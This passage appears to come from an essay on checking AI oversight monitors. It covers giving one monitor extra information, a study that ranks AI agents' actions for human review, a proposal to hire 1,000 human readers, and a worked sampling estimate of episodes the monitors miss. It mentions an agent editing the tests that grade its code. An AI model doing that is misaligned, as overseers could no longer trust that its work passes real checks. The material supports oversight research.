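The simplest approach is to give one monitor more information than the others, such as the model's full reasoning, records of every network connection, or the correct answer to the task. Researchers can also look for misbehavior that nobody has told a monitor to expect. *Hodoscope* (2026) tests a method that chooses the order in which a human reviewer sees AI agents' actions, without using a list of known violations. It measures how many actions the reviewer must inspect before reaching a confirmed violation, such as an agent editing the tests that grade its code. Researchers could then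 plant the new kinds of violation found this way as test cases for the ordinary monitors.

Human readers could be the outstanding examiners that Feinstein wanted the IRS to identify. *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, a forum post, suggests spending $5 million a month on 1,000 people to process everything a leading model writes during a training run. Its pessimistic guess is that they would catch about 15 serious incidents a month. Reading at 250 words a minute for eight hours each working day, 1,000 people could cover about 2.6 billion words a month, but OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face incident covered billions of runs. The readers would therefore need software to help them, which might bring back some of the shared errors.

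To estimate a rate, people would only need to read a random sample of what the monitors didn't flag. Suppose five monitors together find 80 bad episodes among 100,000. Investigators then check a random 10,000 of the remaining episodes against system logs and find 3 more. That implies about 30 missed episodes and a total of about 110. Because the investigators found only 3, the 95% interval for missed episodes runs from about 6 to 88, which puts the total between about 86 and 168. The estimate would still leave out any misbehavior that neither the monitors nor the logs can reveal.
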